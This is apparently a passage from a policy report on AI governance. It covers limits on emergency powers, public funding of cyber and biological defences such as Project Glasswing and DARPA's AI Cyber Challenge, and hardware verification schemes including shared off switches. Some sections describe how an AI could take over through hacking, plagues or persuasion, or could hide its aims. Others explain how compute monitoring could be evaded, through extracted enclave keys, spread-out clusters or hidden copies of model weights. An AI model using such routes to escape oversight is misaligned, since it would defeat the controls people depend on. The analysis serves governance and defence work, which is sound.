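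Supporters of centralization could object that 31 percent of one house might end a restriction that was preventing a catastrophe. But the first order and two renewals would give Congress 134 days to pass an ordinary law, which would not need a 70 percent majority. The requirement for rising majorities would also be weaker in the US than in South Africa, because a later Congress could remove it with an ordinary law.

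A court should be able to hear a challenge within days, see the classified evidence and suspend the order. Customers as well as developers should be able to sue, since a developer that needs the government's goodwill may prefer to negotiate. The court should also be able to rule after an order has ended, so that the government cannot avoid a judgment by withdrawing the order. Courts have curbed emergency powers before. The Supreme Court recently struck down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs, but only about a year after the first of them began.

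To deal with a missed vote, the law could let a judge extend a ban on publishing particular weights by 30 days if the government showed that those weights met the original trigger. The judge could not extend any other restriction. The centralizing camp would gain protection against an accidental and permanent release, and the decentralizing camp would still see the government's wider powers end on time.

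Whenever possible, officials should freeze a model or data centre without taking it over. The company would keep the weights under seal, and the government could not use the idle computers to train or run its own models. If officials must seize something, they should return it within a fixed time, pay for the losses and delete all their copies of the weights. It is easy to check that computers have been returned, but a government could hide a copy of the weights, so the law should avoid giving it one.

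Finally, Congress would have to stop presidents from using another power to keep an expired restriction in place, as Bush did with the export rules in 2001. The law should forbid any new restriction on the same model, including under export controls or the DPA, without new evidence. Otherwise a president could reimpose the restriction within days by sending the company a new letter.

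## Can public funding of defensive technology serve both camps?

Licences, delays and emergency powers limit what people may do with AI. A government can also pay for defensive technology, which makes attacks harder or less damaging. Software patches, disease detection and cleaner indoor air help no matter who holds the most capable models.

A rough formula shows why both camps might want this:

expected harm = attempted attacks × chance of success × damage per success

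Suppose criminals attempt 100 serious cyberattacks a year, 5 percent succeed, and each success does $200 million of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If a company publishes a stronger model and the number of attempts doubles, the harm rises to $2 billion. But if better defence also cuts the success rate to 1 percent, the harm falls to $400 million, less than before the release.

The centralizing camp can support public funding of defensive technology because thieves and foreign developers may release dangerous models regardless of the law. The decentralizing camp can support it because reducing a danger weakens the case for restrictions. Neither camp has to concede anything about who should control AI.

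### Buterin's programme

Vitalik Buterin turned this idea into a political programme, which he named d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "acc" is short for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or "differential", which means speeding up some technologies more than others.

His favourite example is Switzerland, which leaves much power to its cantons and decides major questions by referendum. He thinks it survived partly because its mountains make invasion difficult. He wants engineers to give everyone else similar protection, and he divides the work into four kinds of defence.

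| Kind of defence | What it covers | One of Buterin's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | War and broken supply chains | Satellite internet that kept Ukraine connected |
| Biological | Natural and engineered diseases | Filters and ventilation that remove viruses from indoor air |
| Cyber | Digital attacks where people can easily agree who the attacker is | Phone chips that stay secure if someone hacks the rest of the phone |
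| Information | Conflicts where people dispute who the attacker is | Community Notes, which corrects social media posts when users across the political spectrum approve the correction |

Nielsen (2023) admired Buterin's vision in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* but doubted that people could sort technologies into offensive and defensive ones. A country can kill people by withholding a vaccine, yet nobody would call the vaccine a weapon. AI models that find software flaws are harder to classify, because attackers and defenders want the same list of flaws.

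Nielsen's larger question was who would pay. Buterin wants people to build defensive products and make money from them, but he didn't explain how the market would have to change for that to happen.

### Why markets buy too little defence

Buyers of defensive technology often get only a small part of the benefit. A landlord who spends $100,000 on air filters might gain $60,000 because tenants value the cleaner air, while the people those tenants would have infected gain another $200,000. The filters are worth far more to society than they cost, but the landlord loses $40,000 by buying them.

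The same problem affects people who invent defences. Nielsen points out that the makers of the Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. He thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times the profit, because other companies would then have more reason to prepare for the next pandemic.

Decentralized defence can also be hard to make money from. Companies often profit by controlling something that customers have to use, and Buterin wants to remove such central points of control. A company that publishes its vaccine recipe or security software for anyone to copy has to find another source of income.

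Businesses do pay for some protection. Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, runs a patching service called Lightwell that had fixed 400 flaws in open-source software by October, according to *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026). But a business has little reason to pay for fixes to software it doesn't use.

Governments could also encourage better defences without spending much. In *d/acc*, Buterin suggests making the owners or operators of equipment legally liable if an AI takes over the equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Power companies and laboratories would then have a reason to secure their systems, and officials would not have to choose which defences to fund. However, a small hospital could go bankrupt over an attack it had no realistic way to stop.

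### Grants, prizes, purchases and early access

Grants suit work that nobody can sell, such as maintaining free software. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, set up in 2022, had put more than €20 million into about 60 open-source projects by the end of 2024. The funder pays before it knows whether the work will succeed, so it may reward people who are good at writing applications.

Buterin would rather spread the choice of projects among many people. Under quadratic funding, which he helped develop, members of the public make small donations and a central fund tops them up according to a formula. If n people give amounts c₁ to cₙ, the project receives

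(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

A project with 100 donors who each give $1 gets $10,000, while a project with one donor who gives $100 gets only $100. In practice, the fund scales the payments to fit its budget. Buterin concedes that this funding method can turn into a popularity contest where obscure but essential software gets nothing.

He now favours "deep funding", in which jurors answer narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. AI models fill in the comparisons jurors don't have time to make, and the organisers give most weight to the models that best match the jurors' answers.

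In an advance purchase commitment, a government promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. In July 2020 the US government agreed to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine, but only if regulators authorised it and the companies delivered. An earlier commitment of $1.5 billion, from five governments and the Gates Foundation, paid for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poor countries. Economists estimated in 2020 that this second programme had reached 150 million children and saved 700,000 lives.

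| Method | When the funder pays | Who loses if the work fails | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Before the work | The funder | Success is hard to judge in advance |
| Prize | After a contest | The competitors | People may never adopt the winning tool |
| Purchase commitment | On delivery | The supplier | The buyer has to specify the product first |
| Early access to a model | During the work | Mostly the defenders, who supply the staff | The developer usually chooses the defenders |

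### A prize for repairing software

From 2023 to 2025, the US military's research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, the largest test of prizes for AI cyber defence. Teams had to build systems that could find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA (2024) put the total prize money at $29.5 million.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the final. Seven of the original 42 teams each received $85,000 in cloud computing and $50,000 in language model credits. Their systems worked alone for about 143 hours on 53 challenges drawn from real software, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. A working repair earned up to six points, and proof that a flaw existed up to two. Submissions made at the deadline earned half the points.

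The systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86 percent) and repaired 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, the rates were 37 and 25 percent. On average, teams submitted a patch within 45 minutes. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11.

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that computing and model use in the final cost $359,000, or about $152 per successful task, so the systems were cheap to run once the teams had built them. The winners also had to publish their code, so a hospital or a volunteer programmer can use it without asking permission.

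The planted flaws resembled ones programmers had found before, and the organisers supplied test programs that gave the systems entry points into the code, so the task was easier than finding flaws in ordinary software. DARPA and its health counterpart added $1.4 million, equal to about 5 percent of the main prize fund, to help teams install their tools in real infrastructure. If defenders don't adopt the tools, the main prize fund will have done little to protect them.

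### Project Glasswing's backlog

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, tested whether defenders could use a head start. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws of all kinds, and Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser.

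By October, Anthropic was reporting at least 129,000 verified flaws from the partners' work between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Outsiders cannot check most of this. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own software quietly, so their fixes don't appear in Anthropic's public records. The security expert Bruce Schneier found the data suspicious and objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the company was asking people to trust it.

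The public can follow Anthropic's separate search of open-source software more closely. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by the maintainers | 629 |

The reported flaws include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be false alarms.

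*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger. It also noted that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that, among flaws assessed by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3 percent those ratings.

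By Anthropic's count of 629 patches, the maintainers have fixed about 12 percent of the 5,087 reports they received. This is a fairer measure than comparing 217 fixes with nearly 38,000 possible flaws, which makes the project look worse than it is because the maintainers don't know about most of those flaws.

Even that figure points to a long delay. Anthropic's count of patched flaws rose by 208 in about two months, ending 2 November. At that pace, maintainers would need more than three years to patch the 4,458 flaws still open, even if nobody reported any more. The wait may be shorter, since some reports need no patch and Anthropic may miss some fixes. Still, several maintainers asked the company to slow its reports because they couldn't keep up.

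Many of these maintainers are volunteers. Businesses with paid staff repaired their own code much faster, using another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Trail of Bits, the security company that came second in DARPA's contest, also sends maintainers proposed fixes. Maintainers have merged fixes for 466 of the 2,036 potential bugs the company has reported, or about 23 percent.

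Public money could therefore do more good by paying people to repair software than by funding another way to find flaws. If each open report took two days of a programmer's time at $1,000 a day, clearing the backlog would cost about $9 million, less than a third of DARPA's prize fund. Newly hired programmers would need time to learn the code, and the maintainers would still have to check their work. For now, AI-written patches need checking too, because they can introduce new flaws.

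### From a patch to a protected user

A patch protects only the people who install it. Security researchers usually publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch appears, so that users have time to update. But attackers can learn from the patch where the flaw was, and capable models shorten the time they need to exploit it.

Many organisations are slower than that. Verizon's 2024 survey of data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on a US government list of those under active attack. Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows in March 2017, but two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to lock computers in some 150 countries, including computers in British hospitals where staff had not installed the patch.

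Maintainers take two weeks on average to patch serious flaws found by Mythos Preview. Adding Verizon's figure of 55 days for half of the affected organisations to install a patch gives 69 days, well within the four to seven months by which open models trail closed ones. The other half may take much longer, and some old medical and industrial equipment cannot be updated at all. Public funding could also pay for small hospitals and water companies to replace this equipment.

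VulnCheck counted 442 published flaws whose discovery was credited to Anthropic or the project, and knew of attacks using only two of them. The count doesn't show whether this is because patches arrived in time or because attackers had little use for most of the flaws.

### Which defenders get the model?

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in June, but most of the world's hospitals, schools and small companies remained outside.

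Anthropic has since opened three levels of access to security teams that pass its checks. The Hacker News reported that Anthropic tested these levels on 50 cybersecurity tasks with Claude Opus 5.5. Without special access, the safeguards blocked every task at the first request. At the lowest level, meant for work such as responding to attacks, they blocked 46. At the next level, which also allows authorised break-in tests, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards.

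Hugging Face ran into this problem after the July break-in, when closed models refused to analyse the attack and the company turned to open ones. A company under attack may have no time to apply for approval, and the developer of an open model cannot switch it off during the emergency.

The case complicates any plan to combine tight restrictions with generous funding for defence, because the defensive technology was itself an open model. Attackers can also download the same model. A government could reduce the need for open models by funding a public emergency service that gives any organisation under attack immediate, supervised help from the best closed models. The decentralizing camp would still want open models as a backup, in case the service refused to help a critic of the government.

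### Biology gives attackers more time

Software defenders can send a patch around the world in minutes, but Amodei fears that biology will favour attackers far more than software does. In the July statement published by Anthropic, he cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines, as evidence that biological defence takes years even when it goes well.

Warp Speed cost roughly $18 billion. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the vaccine maker Moderna had a design within days. The company's first volunteer received a dose in March. But regulators did not authorise a vaccine until December, and much of the world waited until well into 2021 or later for doses. A model that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only a few days, because most of the time went on testing, manufacturing and distribution.

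Governments could shorten those stages by preparing before an outbreak. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, including $24.2 billion on vaccines. The plan called for the ability to design, test and authorise a vaccine within 100 days of recognising a threat, and to produce enough for every American within 130 days. Congress never funded the plan in full. Buterin hopes for a timeline of about a month, with vaccines that local facilities can make from open instructions and people can take as a nasal spray.

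Even a month may be too long if a virus spreads quickly, so the best case for biological defence starts with measures that work before anyone has identified it. Filters and ventilation remove many airborne germs, whatever their genetic sequence. Far-ultraviolet lamps could also work against unidentified germs, killing them with light that barely penetrates human skin. In a 2022 experiment, the lamps cut airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98 percent within five minutes.

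These measures don't have to stop every infection. An outbreak shrinks if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Take a virus that would normally spread to three people. If cleaner air halves transmission, and masks and staying at home cut the remainder by 40 percent, the average becomes

3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9

Starting from 1,000 cases, the fifth round of infections would then contain about 590 new cases, compared with 243,000 without the measures. But if the virus normally spreads to six people, each case would still infect 1.8 others on average under the same measures, and the outbreak would keep growing.

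Air filters are fairly cheap; putting two $300 machines in each of a million classrooms and waiting rooms would cost $600 million, before electricity and replacement filters. A government could install them within a year or two if manufacturers expanded production. Rebuilding ventilation systems would cost more and take longer. A chamber test does not show how many infections the lamps would prevent in daily life, since people also infect one another at home and at close range.

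Early detection makes every other measure more effective. If cases double every three days, a warning three weeks earlier comes when there are 1/128 as many cases. Laboratories can test sewage for viruses, including some that doctors haven't recognised yet. However, an engineered virus that caused no symptoms for weeks could spread widely before sewage tests or hospitals detected it.

Amodei is probably right about vaccines on their own. His comparison is weaker for a country that already has clean air, sewage testing and stocks of good masks, but no large country has all three. Until one does, a rule that assumes strong biological defence would leave people exposed.

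### Defences that put somebody in charge

Air filters, secure operating systems and home-made masks are the easiest defences for the decentralizing camp to support, because nobody can later turn them against the people they protect. They work without collecting people's names or requiring them to obey anyone.

Sewage testing needs more care because a sample from one building could expose the illnesses or drug use of the people inside, though a sample from a whole city reveals little about any resident. Buterin imagines portable air testers that share results using two privacy methods. Zero-knowledge proofs let a device prove that a result is genuine without revealing the data behind it, and differential privacy adds small random errors so that nobody can pick out one person.

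Automatic software updates get patches to users quickly, but they also centralize power, because whoever controls the updates can install harmful code on every machine that receives them. In 2020, hackers suspected of working for Russia slipped malicious code into an update from the American company SolarWinds, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it. Public funding could pay for independent checks on updates before they go out.

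Mass monitoring is the extreme case, and spending a defence budget on it would serve only one camp. In *d/acc*, Buterin quotes a hypothetical proposal to fit everyone with a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and sound for computers to inspect. The tags might catch someone making a virus at home, but they would also give the government the surveillance power that the decentralizing camp fears most.

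Funding can concentrate power in a less obvious way if one agency chooses every project. Balvi, a fund that Buterin supports, requires the projects it pays for to be open source. A government could set the same condition for research that is safe to publish. People could then keep using a defence even if the agency lost interest or its politics changed.

### When the attacker is an AI

Defensive technology could also reduce the risk of losing control of AI, because an AI would need some means of taking over. Buterin lists three: hacking computers, creating a plague, and persuading people to trust it or distrust one another. Cyber, biological and information defences would each make one of these harder, whether the attacker was a person or a machine.

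Defence helps less if the AI is far more capable than the people who built the protections. It might find a way in that nobody thought of, and patching a computer doesn't help when an employee hands over the password. Better defence also doesn't help a company find out whether its own model is hiding its aims.

Buterin's optimism rests partly on problems such as smog and the damaged ozone layer, which people solved after the harm became visible. That record is less reassuring about a takeover, since people might not get a second chance. Critics in the AI safety community told him that his programme would work if strong AI were 50 years away, but that strong AI might be only three years away. He found this the most compelling objection to his first essay, and responded by supporting legal liability, and possibly a way to pause industrial AI hardware, as temporary measures while defences improve.

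Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a less urgent view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They call societal resilience, the ability of institutions to absorb shocks and recover, the most neglected defence against AI risks, and want governments to reform institutions so they can adapt.

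Glasswing's backlog supports part of their argument, because models found flaws much faster than people could repair them. But slow repairs can also help an attacker, who needs only one hospital that hasn't installed a patch. If AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly, slow institutions may be a reason to restrict AI as well as to invest in resilience.

### Which restrictions could defence replace?

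A government could tie the end of a restriction to defenders' progress when the danger is one they can measure and fix. For example, it might allow a company to publish a model with strong hacking skills once 95 percent of hospitals and power companies had fixed the serious flaws the model could find. This would assure the centralizing camp that repairs came before the release and give the decentralizing camp a clear condition for ending the restriction. It would settle the dispute over that model, although a stronger one could find new flaws and start the dispute again.

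Biological defence would mostly gain time. Clean air and faster vaccines could reduce the harm from many viruses but might fail against one designed to evade them. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy a civilisation and are simple to make once somebody knows how. If such recipes exist, he thinks the only sensible protection is for nobody to learn them. Supporters of d/acc would then have to accept either some permanent secrecy or the risk.

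Public funding would also not address much of the fear of unchecked power. Secure phones and private communications make surveillance harder, but they don't stop a government with the only advanced model from using it in war or to run its police. Such a government might prefer weak public defences, since a vulnerable population gives it a reason to keep the model to itself. Lawmakers could counter this incentive by giving the defence programme guaranteed funding for several years and an independent board, and by requiring officials who want to extend a restriction to explain why the defences are still unfinished.

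## Can oversight be verified without one party in charge?

Better defences take years to build, so some governments may want to limit dangerous AI work in the meantime. They would need to know what is happening inside data centres, including those in other countries. The simplest approach is to give inspectors full access to the computers and an agency the power to switch them off. But the inspectors could steal a company's models or read its customers' messages, and the agency could use that power against a critic or a foreign competitor.

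Engineers are trying to replace that access with evidence that both sides can check. A data centre's operator would show that it was following an agreed rule, such as a cap on the size of training runs, while revealing almost nothing else. Several parties would share control of any off switch. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, present such verification as a way to avoid choosing between wide access to AI, which makes misuse easier, and tight restrictions, which entrench power.

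*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted computations from prohibited ones. Electricity use can reveal a large cluster of chips, but Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that it cannot by itself show whether the chips are training AI or doing other heavy computing, such as a climate simulation.

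### Proofs that reveal very little

Many of these methods start with a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, a changed file gives a different one, and nobody can practically work back from the hash to the file. A company can therefore hand over the hash of a model without revealing the model. If an inspector examines the model a year later, a matching hash shows that it is the same one.

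Attestation is a device's cryptographic proof of what software it is running or what work it has done. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside a chip, and the chip uses the key to sign a hash of its software. Someone in another country can then check that the signature came from a genuine chip and that the hash matches the approved program.

A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that encrypts its data before sending it to the computer's memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. This lets two organisations that distrust each other work together. For example, a developer and a government could both use attestation to check the program inside the enclave. The developer could then send in its model, and the government could send in its secret test questions. Both would learn the score, but neither would see what the other supplied.

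Buterin suggests using zero-knowledge proofs to share air-test results privately. A developer could use the same method to show that an answer came from the model whose hash it had published, without disclosing the weights. The checker wouldn't have to trust the developer's chips, but producing the proof can take far more computation than producing the answer.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that takes milliseconds instead of minutes. The check relies on the finding that two models with sufficiently different outputs also differ in their internal activity. Another version has two servers answer the same request and requires at least one of them to be honest. If they disagree, the checker can identify the wrong one in a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the model's size. If each step halved the part in dispute,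 the checker would need about 40 steps for a model with a trillion parameters. Both methods check only a finished model's answers, not how a developer trained it.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A genuine chip is running an approved program | What other chips are doing |
| Secure enclave | Only the agreed program can read the data inside | Whether someone has another copy of the data outside |
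| Zero-knowledge proof | A stated calculation gave a stated result | Whether the calculation was worth doing, or what else the computer did |

These methods can show that a developer ran an agreed safety test on the same model it later released. None of them can show that the model is safe, and people still have to choose a good test.

Attestation and enclaves also depend on the chip's key staying secret. SecurityWeek reported that academic researchers with physical access to the machines had extracted such keys from Intel and AMD systems, and could use them to undermine Nvidia's version. A company under inspection normally has that access because the machines are in its own building.

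### Buterin's weekly signatures

In *d/acc*, Buterin describes what he would support if he became convinced that legal liability was too weak. He wants the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people more time to prepare. A simple version would require owners to register their hardware and verify its location. His more advanced version has five steps:

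1. Manufacturers put a trusted chip in industrial-scale AI hardware, but not in consumer devices.
2. Three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, each publish a signature once a week.
3. The trusted chip checks for all three signatures and stops the hardware if any is missing.
4. The same signatures work on every machine. The chip could also demand proof that the bodies had posted them on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter.
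5. Inspectors check machines at random to make sure that nobody has disabled the switch.

The fourth step makes the switch all-or-nothing, because any signatures the bodies published to keep one army's computers running would also keep everyone else's running. This makes it technically difficult to exempt militaries, as Buterin expects ordinary safety laws to do. He also thinks the nuisance of going online every week would create pressure against extending the switch to home computers.

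But an all-or-nothing switch cannot stop one reckless laboratory without stopping the others. It would also cut off vaccine researchers who rent computing power from a data centre. The bodies could reasonably use it only in an emergency severe enough to justify stopping almost everyone.

Because the hardware needs all three signatures, any one body can stop it. That would reassure the centralizing camp, but it would also let a single body hold most of the world's AI computing hostage. Accidents are a problem too. If each body had an independent 1 percent chance of failing to sign in a given week, the chance of getting through a year without a worldwide shutdown would be

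0.99^(3 × 52) ≈ 21 percent

If two signatures out of three were enough to keep the machines running, the chance of an accidental shutdown during the year would fall from 79 percent to about 1.5 percent. But stopping the machines in a real emergency would then take two bodies instead of one.

Buterin intends the pause to last one or two years, but nothing in his design ends it automatically. The machines stay off until all three bodies sign again, so the pause continues if they do nothing, unlike an emergency power with a sunset clause, which would expire. Designers could add a timer that restarts the machines after a fixed period unless all three bodies vote to extend the pause.

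### Sharing control of one model

*Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate*, from the privacy technology nonprofit OpenMined, proposes a narrower kind of shared control. Companies could place a model in a secure enclave that enforces joint decisions about its use. In one version, the company shares control with a national regulator and an ethics committee, and any two of the three can approve a use. In another, thousands of people take part and a set percentage must agree.

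The number of approvals required determines how open the model feels. OpenMined expects that if any two people out of millions could approve a use, the group would almost never refuse one. Such a rule would stop few attackers, since each would need only an accomplice or two. But unlike with published weights, the group could require more approvals after discovering a danger, because the weights would still be in the enclave.

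People cannot vote on millions of requests a day, so they would probably have to approve kinds of use and leave individual requests to automated filters. Whoever wrote the filters would then have much of the power.

OpenMined also suggests separating a model's knowledge from the model. It cites RETRO, a DeepMind model that looked up information in a text database and performed comparably to GPT-3, an OpenAI model 25 times its size. A company could publish a model like RETRO but keep the biology part of its database in an enclave under joint control. This would help only if the withheld material was hard to find elsewhere, because users could connect the published model to their own biology database.

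The company could also defeat the scheme by keeping a second copy of the weights. It had the model before the enclave did, and attestation cannot prove that it deleted every other copy. Embedded evaluators could look for other copies, but the public would then have to rely on people as well as cryptography. OpenMined acknowledged that the full system did not yet exist, but thought the system could be ready for large-scale use in two to three years with proper investment.

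### How many of five parties should have to agree?

Both proposals use k-of-n approval, which requires at least k of n designated parties to consent to an action. Cryptography can enforce this rule by splitting a key into n parts so that any k holders can sign together but a smaller group cannot.

Take five parties who must decide whether to allow a very large training run. Each has a 10 percent chance of approving a run it should refuse, and a 10 percent chance of refusing one it should approve. If they make their mistakes independently and three approvals are enough, the chance that they allow a dangerous run is

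10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9 percent

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five parties wrongly approve. The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of possible groups of three and four parties.

| Approvals needed | Dangerous run allowed | Safe run blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41 percent | 0.001 percent |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1 percent | 0.05 percent |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9 percent | 0.9 percent |
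| 4 of 5 | 0.05 percent | 8.1 percent |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001 percent | 41 percent |

Requiring three of five approvals makes each kind of mistake more than ten times rarer than with a single decision maker. Requiring all five almost eliminates wrongful approvals but blocks 41 percent of safe runs.

These figures no longer hold if someone can pressure several parties at once. For example, a dangerous run might need three approvals, and a government that wants it to go ahead might be able to dictate how some of the parties vote.

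| Parties the government controls | Chance that the dangerous run goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 percent |
| 1 | 5.2 percent |
| 2 | 27 percent |
| 3 | 100 percent |

This can happen without anyone giving an order. During a war, all five parties might fear holding back their own side. If that fear led them all to approve in the same 5 percent of cases, even a rule requiring five approvals would allow a dangerous run about 5 percent of the time, roughly 5,000 times the rate in the table.

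The parties' independence from one another therefore matters more than their number. They need different funders, different home governments and separately built computer systems, so that one threat or one hacker cannot compromise most of them. Buterin's requirement for a body without military ties partly meets this need, but large international organisations often depend on the same few governments for much of their funding.

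### What engineers have built

Buterin's switch is a long way off. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware methods in April 2026 and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. These include counting a chip's operations, proving how a developer trained a model, and building limits into the hardware. Ansari cites one assessment that found no working prototypes of such on-chip mechanisms, and another that estimated that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take four more years to spread widely.

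Ansari describes an off-switch design in which engineers scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, and each block must verify a licence for the chip to keep working. Together the blocks would use less than 1 percent of the transistors in an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) argues that built-in switches would also guard against the theft and diversion of chips.

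But the chips already in use have no such switch. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year, every new chip has a switch, and nobody retires old chips. After one year, chips with a switch would provide half of all computing power, and it would take four years for them to pass the 90 percent that Buterin wants to be able to turn off.

Equipment added to existing data centres could arrive sooner. Cankaya's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in June 2026, sets a target of weeks or months for installation. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

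*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a central part of such a system. A device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world would hash all the traffic. A foreign inspector would receive only the hashes, while the operator kept the data. The inspector could later pick hashes at random, and the operator would have to supply the matching data to a sealed facility. Computers there would repeat the work and report whether the work matched what the operator had declared.

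Simple optical parts split the light in the cables, so each country gets a copy of what the other's equipment sends. Each can check that copy without having to trust the other's chips.

Inspectors would need to check only a small sample. If a fraction f of the records is false, the chance of catching at least one in k random checks is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks would catch the operator 96 percent of the time, however much traffic the data centre handles. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but they have not yet tested the complete design. The device also cannot detect results that leave by another route, so guards and sensors would have to rule out hidden connections.

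A failed check doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Cankaya warns that the cause might be a hardware fault or a software error. If inspectors treated every failed check as a violation, false alarms would soon destroy the agreement, but accepting every excuse would make cheating easy. The two sides would need to agree in advance how to investigate a failed check.

A very small test of a complete system is under way. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project to fit monitoring equipment to two servers with a total of 16 H100 chips. The equipment should show where the chips are, how the operator is using them and which model they are running. An independent team at a government-funded research institute will try to defeat the equipment, and the results will be public even if the equipment fails.

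One of Lucid's targets is to estimate computation from electricity use to within 10 percent. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, an error of that size could hide the work of 10,000. Lucid states that its equipment is not good enough for a treaty, that nobody has worked out how to scale it to 100,000 chips, and that it cannot detect computing that an operator hasn't declared.

Very few people are working on these problems. In August 2026, Tom Milton estimated in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that there were about 15 full-time engineers in the field worldwide, and that total spending on verification for international agreements had been under £15 million. Milton runs Amodo, a British company that is building a pilot in Sheffield, and he acknowledges that he would gain from government interest in the field. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* (2026) concludes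 that existing prototypes leave enough slack for developers to get around the limits.

Small clusters are another gap because developers can spread one training run across many sites, each too small to attract attention. Ansari counts this among the main threats to rules based on computing power. A rule could cover smaller and smaller clusters, but it would eventually apply to universities and ordinary businesses.

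Engineers cannot guarantee that a determined government will never break into a chip. Ansari therefore recommends aiming for hardware that nobody can tamper with unnoticed, just as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors try to detect cheating rather than make it impossible. Other countries could then respond to the tampering. If the cheating country could copy a finished model within hours, they would have less time to respond than with a nuclear programme.

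### Would a shared switch become a central one?

Supporters of decentralization can object that chip controls create the means for central control. Once every powerful chip needs permission to run, the hard part of centralizing control, putting a switch in every machine, would already be done. A future government could then replace three independent bodies with one obedient agency.

Chip oversight is already developing around a single government. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA, an American company, announced that it would require cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of NVIDIA products. The requirement applies only to companies outside the US. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips and supports audits by the US export control bureau.

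Congress is considering a broader rule, the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on the location of advanced chips. Depending on the final text, operators could comply through inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips. The industry's trade association called the requirements potentially infeasible, but according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's staff had told him the company could meet them. Reporting a chip's location is much less intrusive than switching it off, but it would get manufacturers and customers used to reporting to the US government.

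Supporters of shared control reply that an open design can protect owners too. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate processor that monitors an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure and enforces agreed rules. The whole system would be open source, so owners could check it for hidden surveillance. David "davidad" Dalrymple, a co-author, said in a talk that owners must be able to trust the device not to help anyone violate their confidentiality. He divided the engineering into six problems and acknowledged that not all were completely solved.

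Publishing a design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Cankaya and colleagues cite research finding that no single technique could give enough assurance against a highly capable adversary who interfered with a chip's design or manufacture. Petrie and colleagues also want the rules to be updatable, which is useful because AI changes quickly. But an update could turn a limit on training runs into a ban on a government's opponents.

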